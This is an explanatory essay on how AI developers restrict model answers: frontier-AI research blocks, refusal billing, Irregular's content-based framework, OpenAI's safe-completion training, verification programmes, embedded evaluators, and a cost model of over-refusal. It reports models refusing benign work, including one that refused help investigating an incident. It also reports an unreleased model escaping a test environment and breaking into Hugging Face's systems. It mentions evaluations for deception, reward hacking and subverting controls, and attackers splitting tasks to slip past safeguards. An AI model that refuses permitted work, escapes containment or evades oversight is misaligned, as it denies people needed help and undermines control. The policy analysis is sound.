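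Some outside organisations have closer access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and UK AISI both tested the new model, and Anthropic gives external evaluators different versions of its models, including some not trained to refuse harmful requests. But permission to test a model isn't necessarily permission to use it as an assistant on unrelated research. Access for testing also depends on the company's choices, and UK AISI was reportedly excluded from testing Mythos 5.1.

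Lambert argues that science depends on independent people evaluating one another's ideas, so it can't advance inside a single organisation. If Anthropic's staff can test a new safety method in a week and outsiders need a month, the company will produce more findings than outsiders can verify. Outsiders are also more likely to study questions a company would rather avoid.

An AI company could reply that giving outsiders better tools for safety would also give some of them better tools for building dangerous models, but the same problem exists inside the company. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

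Fortune (2026) quotes Howard's proposal for the opposite rule. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else could use it. Howard thought the frontier then wouldn't advance "by definition", but a rival could use the model to build a better one. His rule would probably slow the leader and narrow the gap between companies, but it would also help the developers that most worry Anthropic.

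The two sides therefore disagree about which danger is greater. Anthropic's policy makes more sense if rivals have much weaker safeguards and the leading company uses its advantage carefully, while Howard's makes more sense if the main danger is a single company pulling far ahead. Critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser quoted by Goldman, wrote that the episode strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. The policy would serve both safety and Anthropic's commercial interests, so its existence is weak evidence of which mattered more to the company.

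Lambert's request was less drastic than Howard's. He asked for a programme to give academics and non-profit researchers access without these safeguards. He thought a company that wants to control who develops frontier AI should do so by checking who its customers are. Such checks would address the mismatch between topic and purpose, but Anthropic would still have to decide whether a university group that trains large models counts as a safety project or a competitor.

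### The position in late 2026

The restriction is still in place. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, lists "frontier_llm" as a category for blocked requests and warns that harmless machine learning work can trigger it. The guide covers six models, from Fable 5.1 down to the small Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model and category, so the six may not restrict AI research equally.

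The guide justifies this category differently from the June system card. The guide describes the cyber and biology categories in terms of harm, but this one as help with competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. A researcher who reads only this entry would take the restriction for a commercial rule. Anthropic may still have the same safety concerns, since a short entry in a technical guide isn't a full statement of policy.

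Developers can now see which model answered. If they have turned on automatic fallback, the response also normally marks where one model took over from another. After a fallback, Anthropic can send the rest of that conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Those later responses still name the model but don't contain the marker, because no classifier blocked them. One false positive can therefore lower the quality of answers to several harmless follow-up questions, and a researcher who looks only for the marker could miss that the weaker model wrote them.

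Wrongful blocks can also cost money. Anthropic charges for a "frontier_llm" refusal even if the model hasn't produced any output, but it doesn't charge for a cyber refusal in that case. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (word fragments the model reads), a blocked request containing 50,000 tokens of code would cost 50 cents, plus the price of the fallback answer. An agent that works through hundreds of files could run up a noticeable bill.

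Anthropic says it charges for these refusals to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose categories in which it measured low volumes of false positives as of September 2026. A low volume across all traffic can still hide a high rate in a small group, such as safety researchers or nuclear engineers. Anthropic hasn't published the rate for safety researchers.

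Anthropic also hasn't announced the kind of programme that Lambert asked for. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that biologists who pass Anthropic's checks can apply for looser biology safeguards on Mythos 5.1, and that verified access will soon loosen the cyber safeguards too. It mentions no such route for AI research. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* describes a special programme that has given some outside safety researchers access to Claude since 2022, before the model was on sale. That programme predates the Fable restrictions, and its description doesn't promise an exemption from them.

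## Ways to decide without guessing intent from words

An AI company that runs a programme for known researchers doesn't have to guess their purpose from the wording of their requests. It can also judge how much an answer would help someone do harm, regardless of who is asking, or consider more of the user's past activity. Each approach reduces the guesswork but leaves different people worse off.

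### Judging what an answer would enable

Irregular, an AI security company, asked three leading models to carry out the same actions twice, changing only the introduction to the request. All three refused one version and complied with the other. In February 2026 the company published a framework for avoiding this inconsistency, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues). Security experts rated requests on five criteria and ignored the user's stated purpose.

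In the request that the models treated inconsistently, someone asks an AI agent to search a company's cloud storage for files that probably contain passwords, copy them and clear the activity logs. The experts rated it as follows.

| Criterion | What it measures | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful; it would do core steps of a theft |
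| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user meant harm | Moderate; passwords can open other systems |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer shows | Low to moderate; these are standard cloud operations |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Limited; it might help in a rare audit or investigation |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders ask for this | Low; they seldom clear logs |

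Under the framework, the developer chooses the final rule. The strictest sample policy allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate, so it would refuse this one however it was introduced. More permissive policies use all five criteria.

Linder and colleagues estimate how useful an answer would be to an attacker from two quantities:

added harm ≈ increase in the chance that the attack succeeds × harm if it does

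Suppose checking a program's code for weaknesses raises the chance of a $10,000 fraud by 20 percentage points and the chance of a $5 million data theft by 1 point. The expected added harm is $2,000 for the fraud and $50,000 for the theft. A developer could use the average, $26,000, or the worst case, $50,000.

The ratings can separate requests that a list of attack techniques groups together. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for help making a program start automatically, one on Windows and one on network equipment. MITRE's catalogue puts both under the same technique. Irregular's experts rated the Windows request low-risk and quite common, because ordinary software often starts this way and antivirus programs would probably notice abuse. They rated the network equipment request medium-risk and uncommon. The hospital employee's question about malware that survives a restart is much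 closer to the Windows request.

Even so, the strictest sample policy would require refusing the Windows request, because the experts rated its defensive benefit as negligible. They gave the same rating to converting pictures from one file format to another, so the policy, taken literally, would require refusing that too. A developer would therefore first need to decide which requests concern cybersecurity at all, and such judgements about topic are sometimes wrong.

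Irregular wrote the criteria for cybersecurity, but they suit safety engineering fairly well. A fault tree for the cooling plant, which doesn't explain how to make the pumps fail, would rate low on contribution and high on defensive benefit. A detailed malware report would rate higher on contribution and also high on benefit. The framework shows that conflict, but somebody still has to decide whether the contribution or the benefit matters more.

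Irregular's experts made the ratings by hand. A working safeguard would need a classifier trained on such ratings, and that classifier could again learn to react to a request's resemblance to harmful ones. The experts also disagreed on some points, such as how much experience one task required, and they relied mostly on their own careers to estimate how often defenders make a request. Linder and colleagues think real usage data would be better for these estimates.

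A larger weakness is that the framework rates one request at a time. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a short summary of the work, cites GTG-1002, an espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as a case where attackers split harmful work into harmless-looking pieces. Each piece would get a low rating for its contribution, so Linder and colleagues consider their framework necessary but not sufficient.

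### Answering in less detail

OpenAI also shifted its focus from the request to the answer. It had previously trained models to either comply fully or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how badly this can fail. Given two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks material from a distance, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered one and flatly refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

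The replacement, safe-completion training, has two stages. The model first trains on examples in which it consults a written policy and picks one of three responses: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It then trains on further requests, and graders score each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h) and safety (s).

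reward = h × s

Here are some invented scores for a question about how a kind of malware spreads.

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General explanation with some risky details | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| General explanation and advice on detection | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The model gets the highest reward for explaining the malware in general terms and helping the user detect it. If the graders rewarded only correct refusals, it might learn to say nothing useful. OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match, so the test is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than whether the request sought, or closely resembled, instructions for wrongdoing.

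Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which was trained with the new method. Human reviewers, who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, judged answers to 2,000 real prompts on topics related to wrongdoing.

| | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
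| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (safe completion) | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair is the better evidence, since GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. Mistakes also tended to be less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The overall gain in helpfulness overstates the benefit to engineers, because the gains were small on the benign and dual-use prompts they send. When an AI grader scored about 9,000 prompts, the controlled pair differed most on malicious ones, by more than a point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal gets 1 on this scale and a refusal with safety advice gets 2, so a model can gain a whole point without providing anything the user asked for.

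In the fireworks example, GPT-5 withheld the figures that o3 had given and suggested certified equipment, the manufacturer's data and a circuit template without numbers. That approach is more consistent and probably safer, but o3's answer was more useful to a legitimate display technician who needed the figures.

Safe completion works best when the useful part of an answer is less specific than the dangerous part. An engineer drawing a fault tree needs "relief valve fails closed", not a method of jamming the valve, so she loses nothing. A malware analyst often needs the detail that the model leaves out. Later work such as *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal boundary and tries to make refusals more constructive, which makes a mistaken refusal less annoying but still leaves the analyst without her answer.

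OpenAI's method still uses stated intent in one case. If a user clearly says he wants to hurt someone, the model should refuse even general information that it would give anyone else. Claims of good purpose carry little weight because an attacker has a reason to make them, but he has no reason to admit a bad purpose, so an admission is much better evidence. This rule will only catch careless attackers, though.

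### Checking who is asking

The other way to get better evidence of purpose is to collect it before the conversation starts. Anthropic does this for security work through its Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which admits people under rules called Trusted Access for Cyber.

| Programme and tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
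| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research |

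Defense Access clearly covers the hospital employee's malware question. Her hospital would give Anthropic its legal name, address and registration number and confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication. Anthropic aims to decide in two days, though it has quoted seven business days elsewhere. An independent researcher needs a paid account and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie.

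Penetration testers have to provide more evidence. An in-house red team must show evidence of its employer's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide certifications, published work or a redacted report. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but is running late because of high demand. It reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government and sets no target date for those decisions.

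Approval unlocks a category of work, but at every tier Anthropic still prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It also warns that its classifiers may block permitted work. Users need separate approval to serve clients under the programme, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

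Monitoring also continues. Anthropic waives its usual data retention only for internal work by organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. OpenAI keeps some safeguards in place even for Daybreak Red and doesn't exempt members from data retention by default. Its looser settings stay off until an approved user turns them on.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ in what they offer individuals. All of Anthropic's tiers include Claude Mythos 5.2, its strongest public model, so a verified bug hunter working alone can use it with looser safeguards. OpenAI reserves reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra for Daybreak Red, which individuals can't normally join. Even on the older GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue now loosens the safeguards only inside an organisation approved for Red. In OpenAI's own tests of that model, those permissions made a large difference to writing exploits, so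 a researcher working alone misses a great deal.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Approval for cyber work doesn't carry over, so a team that studies both the toxins in a chemical plant and the security of its control computers would need separate approval for each.

These checks show that a person exists and plausibly does the work she describes, but not why she asks a particular question. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company doesn't expect the extra identification to prevent all misuse. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the principle that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Verified accounts therefore still need monitoring.

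### People who find it hard to pass

Verification favours people who have an employer, a track record and paperwork. A student learning to defend a network can apply to Anthropic as an individual but may have no security work to describe yet. Her university could apply as an organisation, but it would need the same kind of evidence as a professional team to get Red Team Access for a class. Students at a defence competition, like those whose prompts Campbell and colleagues collected, would need an approved account before it began.

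Small testing firms can seek Red Team Access without accreditation or public credit for finding a vulnerability. Anthropic instead asks them for a registration at least a year old, at least two testers with offensive security certifications, public information about their services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A consultant who works alone can't meet that standard, however skilled. She could still get Defense Access, but it doesn't cover penetration testing.

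Anthropic accepts passports and national identity cards, so foreigners aren't automatically excluded, but the more sensitive tiers could still be harder for people outside the United States to get. A power company in India or Brazil that wanted Specialized Access would have to explain which of its critical systems it planned to attack, in a review that involves the US government. Some companies, or their governments, may refuse to share that. Certifications also cost money, which matters more to a team in a poorer country.

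A verification scheme can make things worse for the people outside it. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people want help with exploits, 100 of them are attackers, and the scheme admits 80% of the legitimate users and 5% of the attackers.

| | Verified | Not verified |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 7,920 | 1,980 |
| Attackers | 5 | 95 |
| Share who are attackers | 0.06% | 4.6% |

Verification works well here for the people it admits. But attackers made up 1% of the whole group before the scheme, and they now make up 4.6% of the people it leaves out. A developer could reasonably respond by tightening the ordinary safeguards, and the 1,980 legitimate people without the right documents would then get less help than before, although nothing about them had changed.

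Companies can reduce this drawback by letting people benefit from a model without prompting it freely. Anthropic allows approved firms to do security work for customers who see only the results. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the company also put Mythos 5 into its Claude Security product and announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. A small clinic might get most of what it needs this way, but students and researchers would get much less because they have to try things for themselves.

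### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI safety research has no verification programme like those for security and biology. Instead, a few outside organisations work inside an AI company. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six people company equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

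Anthropic says it keeps some information about its safety work secret because releasing it could help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it shows the information to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. It wants evaluators who have expertise and no equity in the company. Someone can check both in advance, so a classifier doesn't have to infer from a request whether a METR researcher means well.

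Evaluators also want information they can't get through an outside account. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders usually test a model shortly before release, but some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every use. Loosening the safeguards on a public product wouldn't help evaluators test earlier or examine those procedures.

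In November, OpenAI signed up four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

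OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but says the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

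Wider access doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. METR's first assessment under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November and examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic gave much the same reason in June for restricting Fable 5's help with AI research. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions about risk and to reveal that the redactions existed. Apollo Research has negotiated a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. If evaluators lacked that right, readers might mistake a heavily edited report for a complete one.

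Embedding outside evaluators in an AI company suits a few experts who study that company's own models. It doesn't help a university group that wants Claude's help with a training experiment, and it couldn't be extended to every such group because each visitor needs office space, supervision and a contract. The evaluators also depend on the company they evaluate for access, though Apollo Research and METR can at least tell the public if the terms are poor.

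### Looking at more of the user's history

A safeguard can also use more context, such as the rest of a long conversation or what the account has done over the past month. Linder and colleagues suggest extending their framework to use this kind of context to catch attacks like GTG-1002. Anthropic used even broader context for its nuclear classifier by reviewing several users' conversations together.

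As an invented example, suppose 1% of requests for some risky task come from attackers, and 60% of defenders' accounts but only 20% of attackers' accounts have a long record of questions about patching and hardening. The chance that a request comes from an attacker is then about 0.3% if the account has such a record and about 2% if it doesn't. The record is useful evidence, but it puts new users at a disadvantage, because a request from an account opened yesterday would seem about six times as likely to come from an attacker as one from an account with such a record. A hospital that signs up during an attack would have this problem.

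History can also mislead. As with Anthropic's red-teamers, a longer record would make a toxicologist look worse unless the safeguard also knew her job.

Collecting more context reduces users' privacy. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, from the market research firm Forrester, lists mandatory 30-day retention of all traffic as a condition of using the two models. It also warns that safety monitoring is now closely linked to possible government visibility. The files a hospital uploads to investigate malware might contain patient records, and a law firm's files might contain its clients' secrets.

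Stored conversations also give safety engineers reason to worry, because they are likely to work on a hazard analysis with an AI model before anyone has fixed the problems the analysis identifies. An AI company that keeps the conversation for a month holds a list of weaknesses that may still be unfixed. Thousands of such lists from different plants would be an attractive target for thieves. The US government limited bulk access to chemical companies' accident estimates for a similar reason.

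Anthropic is developing a partial remedy called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. This reduces the risk from one large collection held by the AI company. It will probably suit big companies better than individuals, who don't usually run their own cloud storage.

### Where the sides disagree

Campbell and colleagues want models to reason better about intent, while Linder and colleagues think a user's intent can't in general be read reliably from the request. Campbell and colleagues object to models that react to a superficial resemblance to harmful requests and ignore the defensive setting, and Linder and colleagues would accept extra context as a better guide to intent. The two groups disagree mainly about a single request with an unverified explanation attached. Linder and colleagues have the stronger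 case there, because an attacker can copy any explanation that works. But a model can still reason about which purposes a request would serve, which is close to what Irregular's experts did when they rated defensive benefit.

Developers defend broad blocking by pointing to the worst case. Anthropic says its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor biological capabilities unavailable elsewhere. It also cites the US intelligence community's judgment, in its 2026 threat assessment, that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. Given these risks, Anthropic thought it acceptable to frustrate biologists for a few months, with verified access as the eventual remedy.

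Security practitioners reply that attackers can avoid these safeguards. Attackers can download an open model with fewer restrictions, such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and run it themselves. According to Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, state-sponsored groups did this after AI companies banned them. Talos calls the time defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty" that attackers don't face.

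Talos's main example is an emergency in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, and switching to GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response. Hugging Face had the skills to switch because hosting open models is its business, but most victims would have struggled.

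Talos wants each organisation to control its own safeguards. A security team could run a model on its own hardware, rent capacity for a model of its choice, keep an open model in reserve, or share one with others in its industry. Running its own hardware gives the team the most control but is expensive and requires rare skills. A shared model spreads the cost, but every member would need it at once during an attack on the whole industry, and the members would have to agree on the rules.

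The argument that blocking requests does little because attackers can use unrestricted models is strong for routine defensive work and weaker at the frontier. If open models are as good as closed ones, blocking a request hardly hinders an attacker, but defenders can use the open models too. If open models are worse, the block does deny an attacker something. Talos thinks open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so its best point is about the difficulty of switching tools. An attacker has time to choose tools, while a hospital in the middle of an incident has to use what it has already set up.

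Open models don't always comply, either. Kimi K2.6, an earlier model in the same family as one that Talos names, refused even most of the benign protein-design requests in RefusalBench. Restrictions can differ by subject and version, so the ease of getting help with malware doesn't prove that help with dangerous biology is equally easy to get.

Some of the dispute comes down to numbers that vary by subject. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, D the damage if a harmful project succeeds, u the amount by which the answer raises its chance of success, beyond what the attacker could manage with other tools, and c the cost of blocking a legitimate request. Blocking then does less damage than answering if

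p × u × D > (1 − p) × c

Here are three invented cases, with c set at 1.

| Request | p | u | D | Expected damage from answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware help that an open model could nearly match | 1% | 0.0005 | 100,000 | 0.5 |
| Malware help that no open model could match | 1% | 0.005 | 100,000 | 5 |
| Help towards a biological weapon | 0.01% | 0.001 | 100 million | 10 |

The harm from blocking is about 1 in each case, so the developer should answer the first request and block the other two. Talos argues for a lower u and Anthropic for a higher D, and both can be right about different requests. Refusing to help a hospital during a live attack may do 50 times as much harm as refusing when there is no attack. Blocking would then be the worse choice in all three rows, though a developer who took the possibility of a biological catastrophe seriously would probably look for another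 way to help the hospital before accepting that conclusion.

Nobody outside the companies can put real values into this formula. Developers have some evidence about p from their traffic and about u from their capability tests, but they have little about c because they see little of how a refusal affects the person who receives it. Talos advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse. If teams also recorded what each refusal delayed and published the results, developers could estimate c from data.
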